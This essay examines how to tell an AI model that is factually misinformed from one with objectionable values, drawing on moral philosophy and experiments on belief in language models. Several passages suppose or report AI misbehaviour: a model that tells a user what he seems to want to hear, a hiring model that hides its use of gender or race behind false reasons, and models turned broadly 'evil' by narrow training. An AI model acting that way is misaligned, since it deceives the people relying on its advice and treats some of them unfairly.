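# Distinguishing Ignorance from Objectionable Values in AI Systems' Attitudes

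## What it means for an AI system to hold an attitude

An AI system may recommend something wrong or harmful because it is mistaken about the facts, or because it has the facts right but gives too little weight to something that matters morally, such as the suffering of the people its advice affects. Both faults can produce identical advice. Telling them apart is partly a problem in moral philosophy and partly an experimental problem about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

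Suppose a medical school asks a language model whether to begin admitting women, and the model advises against it on the grounds that places are scarce and the school should keep them for men. Two models could give this advice for different reasons, and a dean might find no difference between their letters. The misinformed model believes that women rarely complete the training. It gives women's hopes the same weight as men's, and it would just as readily turn away a group of men with the same record. The discounting model knows that women complete the training as often as men. It advises against admitting them because it gives their interests less weight, so it counts closing a career to a woman as a smaller loss than closing one to a man.

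### Attitudes, beliefs and values

An attitude is a stable disposition to judge, recommend or act for or against something, and it has to show across many prompts (the texts that users and developers give the model) and many settings. A single letter opposing the admission of women does not establish that a model has an attitude against admitting them. The model has that attitude if it also marks female candidates down when it sorts applications, and if it answers in much the same way whether the dean or a student newspaper asks. If the opposition disappears when someone rewords the question, the model probably had no such attitude.

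Beliefs and values are the dispositions that combine to produce an attitude. A common starting point for defining belief is a pair of definitions by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026). To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief, together with one's others, were true. Each definition depends on the other. If women drop out, keeping them out would help to fill the hospitals with doctors. The letter of advice therefore fits the belief that women drop out, but only if the model wants to fill the hospitals.

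A value is a stable disposition to give a certain kind of consideration a certain weight wherever it comes up, which makes it more general than a desire for a particular outcome. A moral consideration is a feature of a situation that counts morally for or against an act, such as the career that a rejected applicant loses in the school's case. A model has an objectionable value when it has a stable tendency to overlook or underweight a moral consideration, and correcting the relevant factual mistakes would not remove that tendency. This second condition excludes the misinformed model, whose opposition to women would disappear if its mistake about completion rates were corrected. Moral philosophers draw a related distinction between "impure" moral ignorance, which rests on a factual mistake, and "pure" moral ignorance, which does not.

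### Where a model's dispositions come from

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, developers give the model the opening of a passage from a large body of existing writing, the corpus, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The developers then adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that govern its calculations, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and they repeat this across the corpus. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example "New Orleans is in", after which a good model should assign a high probability to "Louisiana" and a very low one to "banana". This procedure does not directly reward truth, so if the corpus contains false claims about women and contempt for women, the model learns to predict both.

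Post-training is the later stage that shapes how the model answers and acts. In a common version, people or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and developers train the model to produce more responses like those that scored well. The result is the familiar helpful assistant. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a newer view on which post-training and the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation shape the assistant's character, and the model by default works by predicting what that character would do. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, trains towards a written description of such a character and its values. These characters seem surprisingly coherent. Beckmann and Butlin cite experiments in which further training on a narrow task, writing insecure computer code, gave models a broadly "evil" character that showed up in unrelated contexts.

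### Behaviour as the evidence for belief

Philosophers disagree about whether any of this justifies saying that a model believes that women drop out, or values their careers less. On the most permissive view, interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that the hypothesis must explain what the system would do as well as what it does, and that simpler explanations are better. One could explain why someone bought a coffee by describing the biology of her cells, but that would be far more complex than "she wanted coffee and thought buying one was the best way to get it", without enough extra accuracy to justify the complexity. Dispositionalists hold the similar view that to believe something is to be disposed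 to behave as if it were true. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes "wide" dispositionalism, which also appeals to dispositions to have conscious experiences, from "narrow" dispositionalism, which does not.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the behavioural idea into a measurement. They took cases with an unknown yes-or-no answer, for instance whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, or whether a player in the deduction game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf. They put 16 different questions to each model about each case. Some asked how likely the answer was to be yes, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to vote the player out or accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder then checked whether one hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, which they read as the model's degree of belief, could account for all the answers. For yes-or-no decisions they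 assumed that

logit Pr(yes | *z*) = α + β · logit(*z*), with β > 0,

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*). A stronger belief must therefore make "yes" more likely. The formula also gives each question a threshold, the value of *z* at which the model is as likely to choose yes as no. It lies where logit(*z*) = −α/β.

They inferred *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time and explained 60 to 90 percent of the variance. Predictions for weaker models were much worse. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, asking only for a probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

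Smolin and Wilder also posed identical decisions in different words. For someone who maximises expected points, a rule to say yes above a probability of one in three is equivalent to a bet that wins two points or loses one, and to a choice in which a missed case is penalised twice as heavily as a false alarm. Weaker models shifted their thresholds with the wording, while the strongest mostly did not.

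This is good evidence about belief, at least in one-off decisions about a single unknown, but weaker evidence about values. In twelve of the thirteen yes-or-no decisions, the prompt stated the threshold, the odds or how serious an error would be, so the experiment mostly measured whether models apply weights that someone else has given them. The dean in the example supplied no weights, so any weight the model gave to women's careers came from the model itself.

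The behavioural view is weakest when a model's behaviour is unstable. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is potentially the most serious threat to ascribing beliefs and desires to language models, since a slight change in a question can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any one goal. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may host a separate agent, such as one that wants to win at chess or one that wants to write a poem. Or a steady aim, such as pleasing the user, may explain the varied outputs, in which case what the model writes may differ from what it believes. The dean would have reason to worry about the second possibility, since a model that aims to please him may advise against women because he seemed to want that advice, whatever it believes about completion rates.

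Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models have commitments that stay fixed under conversational pressure. Across the models they tested, some lines of conversation led a model to reverse or suspend such commitments, though some newer models resisted longer. They count this as evidence against core beliefs, meaning commitments around which a thinker builds a picture of the world. An attitude can be much less firm than a core belief. A model that advises every ordinary inquirer against admitting women has a worrying disposition, even if a determined critic could change its answer within an hour. Still, the result is a reason to report the range of prompts and pressures over which a model's attitude held when making any claim about it.

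It is also unclear what has the attitude. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, locates it in a virtual entity bound to the thread of a single conversation. Beckmann and Butlin also regard the characters a model adopts as serious candidates. Smolin and Wilder's data suggest that both levels matter. They had two models reason several times about the same case and then give a probability, and about half of the variation in the answers was associated with the reasoning that came before. For the medical school, the useful unit is the assistant people ordinarily meet across conversations, because the pressing question is what it will advise the next school that asks.

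### Internal representations, and the sceptics

Representationalists want more than successful prediction. For them a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right causal part in producing behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein favour looking inside for a practical reason. The behavioural evidence is limited (a model cannot collect on a bet, and it is unclear that it would care about the money), while researchers can inspect and alter every number in the network. They propose four standards, each a matter of degree, for calling an internal representation belief-like:

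- **Accuracy:** what researchers decode from it should be mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it should respect logic and survive rewording, so that "women finish as often as men" and "men finish as often as women" come out alike.
- **Uniformity:** one method of decoding should work across subjects, from medical schools to the locations of cities.
- **Use:** the model should draw on it when producing text, which researchers can check by altering the representation and seeing whether the output changes.

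The evidence so far is mixed. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A small separate program, called a probe, could read the state of each square from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7 percent. Probes have been less reliable at detecting truth. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that identified true sentences with over 80 percent accuracy on a set of common facts, but whose accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent once the set included sentences containing "not". The probes had apparently detected something that only coincided with truth in the original sentences.

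Internal evidence would help in the school's case, because the model's letter of advice may not give its real reasons. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates, relies on race or gender, and justifies its choices on other grounds. The discounting model could similarly cite drop-out rates to the dean that it knows are false. But their standards concern belief, and they point out that output also depends on other things. True beliefs help both a model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive, though the two will behave very differently. A perfect reading of the discounting model's beliefs about completion rates would therefore rule out ignorance on that point but would not show what the model values.

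Sceptics doubt that language models have any beliefs. In the best-known version of this view, a model is a "stochastic parrot" that recombines patterns from its corpus, because its training rewarded only next-word prediction. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet they track the truth about many things as a by-product. Predicting the next word of a physics textbook may well be easier for a system that represents some physics.

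In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that literal meaning requires certain kinds of intention, which language models cannot plausibly have. Goldstein and Levinstein treat meaning and psychology as separate questions. Someone who knows no French and reads French sentences aloud phonetically may mean nothing by them, but she still has beliefs. That seems right, but it does not refute Hattiangadi and Schoubye, because their premise about intentions is a claim about the psychology of language models. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models represent the world, but leave open whether the models' dispositions to act are robust enough for belief and desire.

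### What a sceptic can accept

Distinguishing ignorance from bad values does not require settling this dispute, because stable dispositions are enough to draw the distinction. From here on, "believes" and "values" refer to such dispositions and imply nothing about consciousness. Internal representations still matter as evidence, since they may reveal a disposition that no prompt has yet brought out.

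A sceptic can accept this reading without granting that AI systems really have attitudes. Chalmers speaks of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", and Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that a quasi-belief is defined exactly as interpretationists define belief, minus the claim that this is what belief really is. A sceptic may also treat the whole vocabulary as make-believe, in the spirit of Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*. Smolin and Wilder say that someone could accept all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. But a sceptic cannot reasonably deny that the two models in the example differ. If the school's completion records are added to the prompt, a model with the first set of dispositions changes its advice, while a model with the second does not. This is a claim about the text the models produce, so it can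 be true or false even of a system that only reproduces text.

### Why the distinction matters

First, the distinction helps predict how each model will behave. If the misinformed model accepts the true completion rates, its opposition to admitting women should end, and so should any other bad advice that rested on the same mistake, such as a forecast that a mixed class will yield too few doctors. The discounting model has no such mistake to correct, and its low regard for women's interests will also affect its advice where completion rates are irrelevant, such as on which patients to treat first.

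The distinction also determines the remedy. The misinformed model needs the records, and perhaps some help relying on them over what its corpus contained. Training it to give more weight to women's interests would address a fault it does not have, and might leave the false belief in place to distort its next forecast. The discounting model does need to give those interests more weight. More information will not change that weight and may do harm, because better knowledge makes a system better at pursuing whatever it already pursues.

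## Factual ignorance and moral ignorance

Factual ignorance is lacking a true belief about a non-moral matter, or holding a false one. Moral ignorance is failing to recognise that something is wrong, or that a consideration matters morally. In *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, Harman (2011) discusses a clear case of each.

Anne spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee because she believes it is sugar. She is mistaken about what the powder is, but there is nothing wrong with her moral views about poisoning people.

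The other case, which Harman takes from the philosopher Gideon Rosen, is an ancient slaveholder who believes that he may keep slaves. In this telling, slavery in his world had nothing to do with race or with the supposed inferiority of any group. Armies captured slaves in battle, and people saw enslavement as a misfortune that could in principle happen to anyone. Everyone thought it awful to be a slave, but nobody suggested that it was wrong to keep one. The slaveholder could therefore know every relevant non-moral fact, including how miserable his slaves are, and still think slavery permissible. Real slaveholders probably had some convenient false beliefs about their slaves too, but the example only needs one who did not, and such a person seems possible. (Rosen argues that he may even be blameless, which is a further question.)

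### Pure and impure moral ignorance

Anne is also morally ignorant in a way, because she does not know that she is doing something wrong. But this ignorance is impure because it results only from her mistake about the powder.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates impure and pure moral ignorance with two versions of an example. In the impure version, John presses a wall button that he thinks is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. The entry's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* explains that John does not know that he should not press the button, but only because he does not know what it does. In the pure version, John knows exactly what will happen to Mary. He grew up in an extremely sexist society where people widely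 assume that men may hurt women who seem to threaten their manhood. He sees nothing wrong with doing so, and more information about the treadmill would not change his mind.

The misinformed model in the medical-school example is like John with the light switch, because its view that the school may turn women away depends on its mistake about completion rates. If the discounting model fails to recognise that a woman's lost career counts for as much as a man's, its moral ignorance is pure. It might instead recognise this and still give her loss little weight, in which case its fault is indifference rather than ignorance.

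A person can be ignorant without holding a false belief, either because they considered a question and suspended judgement or because they never considered it. Philosophers call the second case deep ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia's notes give the example of Rosen's slaveholder, to whom it has never occurred that slavery might be wrong. Deep ignorance is easy to miss in a language model because it shows up only as an omission. If a model drafts an admissions policy that leaves out what rejected applicants lose, a reader can't tell from the draft alone whether the model dismissed that loss or never considered it.

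Talk of moral ignorance also seems to presuppose that there is something to know. Non-cognitivists deny this. They think that judging slavery to be wrong means having an attitude, such as dislike or a desire, rather than a belief that could be true or false. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Disagreement* (2021) notes that non-cognitivists and their opponents can agree that conflicting non-moral beliefs often cause moral disputes. Non-cognitivists can therefore accept the account of factual ignorance as it stands, and can say that the slaveholder lacks an attitude they want people to have.

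### A criterion, and where it fails

Harman discusses a principle about blame, the Weaker Lesson, that suggests a way to tell the two kinds of ignorance apart. Suppose an agent acts wrongly while falsely believing some claim *p*, and her action would be permissible if *p* were true. According to the Weaker Lesson, she is to blame for the action only if, and only because, she is to blame for the false belief. Harman thinks this is a better lesson to draw from Anne's case than Rosen's, though she rejects both. We can drop the claim about blame and keep the condition as a test, asking whether the conduct would be permissible if the agent's false belief were true. In Anne's case it would be, since there is nothing wrong with putting sugar in someone's coffee.

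The criterion picks out factual ignorance only if *p* is a non-moral claim. Harman allows *p* to be any claim, including a moral one. The slaveholder would then meet the criterion, because he falsely believes that slavery is permissible, and if that were true, keeping slaves would be permissible. So would anyone else who sincerely holds a false moral view. The slaveholder has no false non-moral belief, so his moral ignorance is pure.

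The misinformed model believes that women rarely complete the training. If that were true, and the school had few places and no better way to predict who would finish, it would arguably be permissible to give the places to others, as it would be for any group with the same record. On that view, the misinformed model passes. The discounting model fails because it has no false belief about completion rates that could justify its advice. But someone who thinks a school must never judge applicants by the average of their group will say that the misinformed model has made a moral mistake as well as a factual one. Anyone who applies the criterion therefore has to rely on their own view of what would be permissible.

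The criterion can give the wrong answer when a false belief causes the conduct but would not justify it even if true. Suppose Anne knowingly puts cyanide in Bill's coffee because she falsely believes that he stole her wallet. Poisoning him would be wrong even if he had stolen it, so she fails the criterion. That result is right about her views on what thieves deserve, but the facts still make a difference to her, because she would spare Bill if someone found the wallet in time.

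A model can have the same combination of faults. Imagine one that believes women rarely complete the training and therefore advises the school to expel the women already enrolled, including those at the top of the class. A low average completion rate would not justify expelling students who are doing well, so the model fails the criterion. Yet it might withdraw the advice once it accepted the true figures, and it might have treated men just as harshly if it had believed the same of them. Its opposition to women would then be due to the factual mistake. Correcting that mistake would still leave the model with a bad principle about how to treat individuals whose group does poorly, and the principle would lead to bad advice again when the model came across a group that really did have a poor record.

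The opposite error is also possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia's notes distinguish acting *from* ignorance, where the agent would have acted differently had she known better, from acting *in* ignorance, where she would have acted the same way. A model might falsely believe that women drop out and might also give little weight to women's careers. It passes the criterion because its belief, if true, would justify the advice, but correcting the belief would not change the advice. It is therefore necessary to ask both whether the belief would justify the conduct and whether the conduct depends on the belief. The definition of an objectionable value is based on the second question.

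Harman also objects that the Weaker Lesson singles out one belief when the agent's whole state of mind is what matters. A person can hold a belief that would license her action alongside others that plainly rule it out. This is a practical worry with language models, because their answers can vary with the question. If a dean gets the answer that women rarely finish and a statistician gets the answer that they finish as often as men, it would be unwise to apply the criterion to the first answer alone and conclude that the model is misinformed.

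Uncertainty needs separate treatment. In a variant of Anne's case, Alice thinks the powder is equally likely to be sugar or cyanide, and she spoons it into Bob's coffee anyway. She does not know that it is cyanide, so she is factually ignorant, but Harman thinks she is directly to blame for poisoning him. Nobody who gave Bob's life its proper weight would take that gamble. The criterion extends naturally to such cases if we ask what would be permissible for someone with the agent's degree of confidence. A model that gives even odds to the claim that women rarely finish could reasonably suggest that the school check its records. If it recommends a permanent ban instead, its uncertainty does not explain the recommendation.

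### Awareness of wrongness and awareness of what makes an act wrong

Philosophers distinguish two ways of being aware of an act's moral significance. Someone who believes that the act is wrong has *de dicto* awareness, as John does if he believes that what he is doing to Mary is wrong overall. *De re* awareness is awareness of the features that make the act wrong, whether or not the person thinks of them as making it wrong. John has this kind of awareness if he believes only that pressing the button will injure Mary.

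Anne has neither *de re* nor *de dicto* awareness. The slaveholder has only *de re* awareness, because he knows that he is enslaving people but does not think it wrong. According to Harman, Anne is ignorant of every fact that would be sufficient to make her action wrong, while the slaveholder knows at least one. The word "every" matters because an act can be wrong for more than one reason. Suppose the medical school has already promised places to twelve women. Turning them away would be wrong because it breaks the promise, in addition to any reason that depends on completion rates. A model that is wrong about the completion rates but knows about the promise still knows a fact that makes its advice wrong.

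Under this distinction, the discounting model has *de re* awareness of what women lose, since it knows that a rejected woman could have finished and will not have the career she wanted. It may or may not also have *de dicto* awareness. If asked whether excluding women is wrong, it could say no, which would make it as morally ignorant as the slaveholder, or it could say yes and still advise excluding them.

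*De dicto* awareness can also occur alone. A child may know that a gesture is wrong because her parents told her so, without knowing whom it offends or why. Similarly, a language model could learn from its corpus which practices people call wrong, and apply the word reliably, without taking any account of the harm those practices do. If so, its calling an act wrong would be weak evidence that it will notice the same harm in an unfamiliar practice that nobody has condemned. Philosophers disagree about which kind of awareness someone needs in order to be responsible for an act, but describing what a model lacks requires asking about both.

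### Disagreement between cultures

The psychologist Karl Duncker argued in 1939 that when one society condemns a practice that another accepts, we have to check whether the practice means the same thing to both before treating their disagreement as evidence of pure moral ignorance. Ragsdale recounts the argument in *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism*. Duncker's example was lending money at interest, which people in biblical times condemned as the sin of usury and which most people now accept. In the earlier period, people generally borrowed because they were in desperate need, and a lender who charged interest was exploiting them. Under capitalism, borrowers often use loans as capital to make a profit, and it seems fair for the lender to get a share. Duncker concluded that people in the two periods were judging different practices.

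Solomon Asch developed the argument in 1952. He pointed out that relativists need people to evaluate the *identical* situation in opposite ways. Asch and Duncker both thought that people's evaluations vary with how they understand a situation, which depends on the context in which they see it. Similarly, when Ragsdale asked people to explain the values they had ranked in a standard survey, he found that what they meant by a value such as equality tended to vary with where they ranked it. Someone who ranks equality last may therefore not be rejecting the same thing that someone else ranks first.

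This warning is useful, but it does not show that apparent moral differences are usually due to factual mistakes. In the usury example, loans served different purposes in the two periods, so the critics of usury and the modern banker could both be right about the loans they knew. Factual ignorance is involved only in disputes like the one over the death penalty, where people disagree about the effects of the same penalty and cannot both be right.

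The Gestalt psychologists' notion of meaning is also much broader than factual belief. Ragsdale applies it to abortion, where he thinks the dispute is largely about whether the fetus is a fully human being. That question is partly biological, but it is also partly moral, because it concerns what claims the fetus has on others. If differences of "meaning" can include moral differences, the thesis becomes very hard to refute. An abolitionist and a slaveholder surely see slavery differently, but that would not show that they disagree about the facts. Separating factual from moral ignorance requires the narrower claim that people who disagree morally often have different *non-moral* beliefs. That claim is plausible, but it leaves open how often those beliefs fully explain the moral disagreement.

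The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a moral disagreement that did not depend on a factual one. In *Hopi ethics* (1954), a book on the Hopi, a Native American people, he reported that the Hopi and white Americans differed in some basic moral attitudes, and he did not think differences in their non-moral beliefs could explain this. Moody-Adams later criticised the study. A result like Brandt's is always somewhat insecure, because the researcher may have failed to ask about a relevant belief. Still, someone who responds to every such report by assuming there is an undiscovered belief is no longer relying on evidence.

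According to *As a Matter of Fact*, Brandt later counted a difference in attitudes as basic if it would remain when people were impartial, fully informed and vividly aware of the relevant facts, and free from abnormal states of mind such as insanity, fatigue or depression. Researchers cannot put two whole societies in those conditions, but they can look for actual disagreements that ignorance, bias and irrationality do not seem to explain.

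John Doris and Alexandra Plakias took this approach in 2008. *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (Fitzpatrick, 2014) describes their two main examples. One comes from Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen's research on the "culture of honour" in the American South. White Southerners were significantly more likely than white Northerners to call violent retaliation for an insult "extremely justified". Employers also received job applications from fictitious men with criminal records. One had accidentally killed a man who boasted of sleeping with his fiancée, in the brawl that followed. The other had stolen a car when his family desperately needed money. Southern employers tended to be more sympathetic to the killer than to the thief, while Northern employers showed no such difference. Doris and Plakias point out that the two groups do not seem to disagree about what counts as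 an insult, or to have relevantly different religious beliefs.

Their other example includes a direct check on factual beliefs. Chinese undergraduates and American undergraduates of European descent read about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. If the authorities do not punish someone at once, the townspeople will riot and many people will die. The authorities cannot identify the murderer, so they frame an innocent man. The American students tended to say this was wrong, and the Chinese students tended to say it was right. The two groups did not differ significantly in their answers to factual questions, such as whether the innocent man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused pain and suffering.

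Critics have questioned how deep these disagreements go. Some argue that Southerners may only be more willing to forgive violence, or may differ from Northerners in how permissible they think it is. The Chinese students tended to hold the townspeople responsible for the innocent man's punishment, which suggests that they cared about what happened to him. Fitzpatrick argues that most moral judgements are quick and automatic, and that the disagreements might disappear if people reflected on their principles and their judgements about cases and revised each in light of the other.

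The story about the mob is the better evidence because the researchers asked about the facts instead of assuming agreement, but it is far from conclusive. The data were unpublished, and failing to find a significant difference does not prove that two groups believe the same things. The students may also have differed on points that nobody asked about, such as whether the townspeople would eventually discover the truth. Even if the disagreement is entirely moral, both groups seem to recognise that an innocent man's liberty and a community's peace matter, and to disagree about how to weigh one against the other. That would be the kind of difference in values that matters for AI systems, but it would not establish that either group is morally ignorant. That would require an argument that one of the weightings is wrong.

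### Whether an animal's pain matters

Suppose a farmer asks two language models whether to pay for an anaesthetic when castrating piglets. Both advise against it, saying that the piglets' pain does not matter.

One of the models believes piglets are not sentient. It thinks their squealing is a reflex, like the jerk of a knee, and that there is no pain for the anaesthetic to relieve. The other accepts that castration hurts a piglet about as much as it would hurt a puppy, but gives the pain no weight because it belongs to a pig. The criterion easily distinguishes the two models. The first model's false belief about sentience would justify its advice if it were true, because there would be nothing wrong with saving the money if piglets felt nothing. The second model has no such false belief. It has *de re* awareness of the pain, and if it sees nothing wrong in causing that pain, its moral ignorance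 is pure.

Actual denials that animal pain matters are often harder to classify, partly because sentience is a hard non-moral question. A model might reasonably be unsure how much a piglet feels, and more unsure about a shrimp. But a model that is unsure is in Alice's position, not Anne's. If it thinks there is an even chance that the piglet will feel severe pain, and a cheap injection would prevent it, its doubts about sentience do not justify ignoring the pain altogether. A model that ignores it is treating an even chance of pain as no chance, and one would want to know whether it would do the same if the piglet were a child.

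Some people who deny that animal pain matters accept that animals feel it. They may hold that only beings who can reason, or who can make and keep agreements, have moral claims. This moral view usually comes with the factual premise that pigs cannot do these things. If the premise is false, the resulting advice rests on a factual mistake, and someone who learned more about pigs might change their mind. But many people think it is wrong to hurt an infant, who cannot reason either, and on that view the premise would not justify the advice even if it were true. The premise, if false, would then be like Anne's belief about the wallet, a mistake that affects what she does but is not the only thing wrong with what she does.

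People's wording can also hide the difference. "Animals don't really suffer" might mean that they have no feelings, that their feelings are fainter or briefer than a human's, or that whatever they feel is not important enough to count as suffering. The last of these is a moral judgement, though it sounds like a factual claim about animals. It is better to ask separately whether the piglet feels anything, how intense the feeling is and how long it lasts, and what anyone would have reason to give up to prevent it. Someone who gives the pain substantial weight but thinks the farm cannot afford the anaesthetic has not denied that the pain matters.

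The belief can also depend on the disregard. A farmer who profits from cheap castration has a motive to believe that piglets feel nothing. If someone refutes that belief, the farmer might decide that the pain is over quickly, and then that piglets forget it. Each belief alone looks like an ordinary factual mistake. But if a new one appears whenever someone refutes the last, and always supports the same conclusion, it is more likely that the farmer never gave the pain much weight.

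## When ignorance excuses and when it is itself a fault

Ignorance often excuses. Nobody would blame Anne for poisoning Bill if she had every reason to think the poison was sugar. The poisoning is still wrong, but judging an act wrong is different from blaming the person who did it. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, gives the example of a kleptomaniac who takes a candy bar. She acts wrongly, but people tend to feel less indignant when they learn that a disorder interferes with her self-control. An excuse is any fact that defeats the presumption that people are to blame for the wrongs they do.

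Rosen thinks ignorance excuses far more often than people suppose, and that moral ignorance excuses under the same conditions as factual ignorance. If he is right, many people who act on objectionable values they sincerely hold are not to blame for doing so.

### Rosen's argument

The argument depends on a distinction between original and derivative responsibility. Suppose a man takes a drug, goes berserk and wrecks his hotel room. If he is to blame for the damage even though he could not control himself at the time, that is because he is to blame for taking the drug. His responsibility for the damage is derivative because it comes from his responsibility for taking the drug, which may be original.

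Rosen published his argument in 2004. William FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, (not the Fitzpatrick who wrote about moral disagreement) reconstructs it in ten steps. The main ones are these:

1. Anyone who acts wrongly either knows that she has most reason to act otherwise or is ignorant of this. Acting against one's own better judgement is called akrasia, and Rosen calls it "clear-eyed" when the agent fully knows what she is doing.
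2. Someone who acts wrongly from ignorance is blameworthy for the act only if she is blameworthy for the ignorance.
3. She is blameworthy for the ignorance only if it resulted from an earlier failure to inquire as she should have, and only if she is blameworthy for that failure.
4. The earlier failure was also either knowing or ignorant. If it was ignorant, she is blameworthy for it only if something earlier still makes her so.

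Rosen gives the example of a surgeon who orders type A blood for a patient who has type B. She does not know the patient's blood type because she forgot to double-check the chart. When she forgot, she was not thinking about the chart, so she did not realise that she was neglecting anything. She is therefore to blame for forgetting only if she is to blame for something earlier. Perhaps she tends to forget charts and should have asked a colleague to remind her. If it never occurred to her to ask, she is to blame for not asking only if she is to blame for something earlier still. She is blameless unless, at some point, she knowingly neglected a duty that led to the mistake. Rosen concludes that all blame begins in knowing wrongdoing.

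He traces blame for ignorance back to a failure of inquiry because he thinks people do not choose their beliefs. A belief, he says, "simply happens in me or to me". Anne cannot just decide to believe that the powder is cyanide, but she can read the label or ask someone, and a person can have a duty to do things like that.

These duties are limited. In Rosen's notes, a walker called Ed watches carefully for signs but misses them and strays onto private land. He could have looked up the boundary at the municipal office before he set out, but that would have been maximal prudence, and morality requires only ordinary prudence. Ed is therefore not to blame for not knowing that he was trespassing.

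In *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), Rosen had already defended applying the same principle to moral ignorance. He would excuse the ancient slaveholder and also Smith, an ordinary American sexist of 1952. Smith saves for his sons' college education but not for his daughters'. Asked why, he would say "because they're girls", as if that settled it. He was raised to find this obvious, as was everyone he takes seriously, and he has no bad science or bad religion to support it. Rosen thinks Smith treats his daughters unfairly and should apologise when he comes to see it. But to see it in 1952, Smith would have had to invent a new moral sensibility, and Rosen thinks it unreasonable to blame him for not doing so.

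Rosen goes further and concludes that nobody can ever be confident that anyone is to blame for anything, because clear-eyed akrasia is hard to tell apart from cases in which someone briefly talks himself into thinking the bad act is fine. FitzPatrick finds this the weakest part of the argument. He reports that he often knows full well, while eating a big bowl of chocolate ice cream, that he should not be eating it. Guilt felt during an act, though fallible, is also often good evidence that the person knows better. This reply is convincing, but it does not address the claim that all blame begins in knowing wrongdoing.

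### Acting while unsure

Alexander Guerrero objected to inferring that people are blameless because they did not know they were doing wrong. Harman illustrates his point with Alice, who went ahead with a credence of 0.5 that the powder was cyanide. We can see that she is to blame without asking how she came to be unsure or whether she should have read the label last week. Rosen later conceded that ignorance is no excuse in a case like hers.

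This concession greatly limits how often ignorance excuses. Harman argues that at best false belief excuses, and that simply lacking a true belief does not. Many people who act wrongly are in Alice's position with respect to morality, since they think their act may well be wrong and do it anyway. They are neither acting in clear-eyed akrasia nor acting on a false belief that, if true, would make the act permissible.

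Forgetting is also a problem for Rosen. In another of Harman's cases, a doctor forgets to check a patient's chart for allergies and prescribes an antibiotic that kills the patient. The doctor believes that she ought to check charts in cases like this, so her failure does not come from a false belief that she may skip the check. Harman does not claim that the doctor is blameworthy, only that Rosen's argument does not show that she isn't. The point also applies to duties of inquiry, because people who fail to ask a question usually do not believe that it is fine not to ask. The regress can therefore stop at an ordinary lapse, with no knowing wrongdoing behind it.

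Alvarez and Littlejohn, in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, offer a stranger counterexample. Someone lists ten things she thinks she ought to do today. Her guardian angel tells her that nine are obligatory and one is forbidden, and offers to say which. She declines, though she has no reason to, and does all ten. She never believes of any particular task that it is forbidden, and she never judges that she ought to accept the offer. She still seems plainly to blame. The example is artificial, but many people do refuse free information.

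Ignorance is reckless when the agent realises that she may well be wrong about something important and acts without finding out, as Alice does. It is negligent when the agent fails, without noticing, to take a precaution that ordinary prudence requires. The surgeon is negligent if she should have arranged a reminder, but Ed is not negligent. Ignorance can also be motivated, when the agent fails to see the truth because she does not want to see it.

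### Ignorance that suits the ignorant

Michele Moody-Adams wrote about motivated ignorance in 1994, before Rosen's papers appeared. She argued against the view that people are blameless for wrongs their culture accepts, pointing out that many accepted practices greatly benefited the people who committed these wrongs. In her view, the members of a whole privileged group, like a single person, can fail to notice something because noticing would be against their interests. The practice then continues partly because people don't want to see what is wrong with it, which makes their ignorance look much less innocent.

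According to Moody-Adams, such people may avoid information and reflection that would expose their mistake, without realizing it. If they are to blame for this, blame does not have to trace back to knowing wrongdoing. Harman draws on Moody-Adams's work to argue that someone may be blameworthy for a motivated false belief even if he inquired as much as anyone could ask, because his motive affected how he interpreted the answers. Rosen would presumably reply that this blames a person for believing, which is something that happens to him. The matter is hard to settle by argument alone, but the reply seems weaker here than in Anne's case, because a belief that someone holds because he wants it to be true did not just happen to him.

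FitzPatrick argues that a person can be to blame for ignorance without wishing to remain ignorant. His example is Mr Potter, a businessman borrowed from the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who closes a firm and puts many people out of work. Potter has considered whether this is right and concluded that it is aggressive but permissible, when it is ruthless and wrong. FitzPatrick thinks Potter must have handled his beliefs badly, because the question is not hard. Potter may have been arrogant, lazy or dismissive of other people's views about business. If he had the ability and the social opportunity to do better, we could reasonably have expected him to, and he is to blame for his error even if he never knew he was being arrogant.

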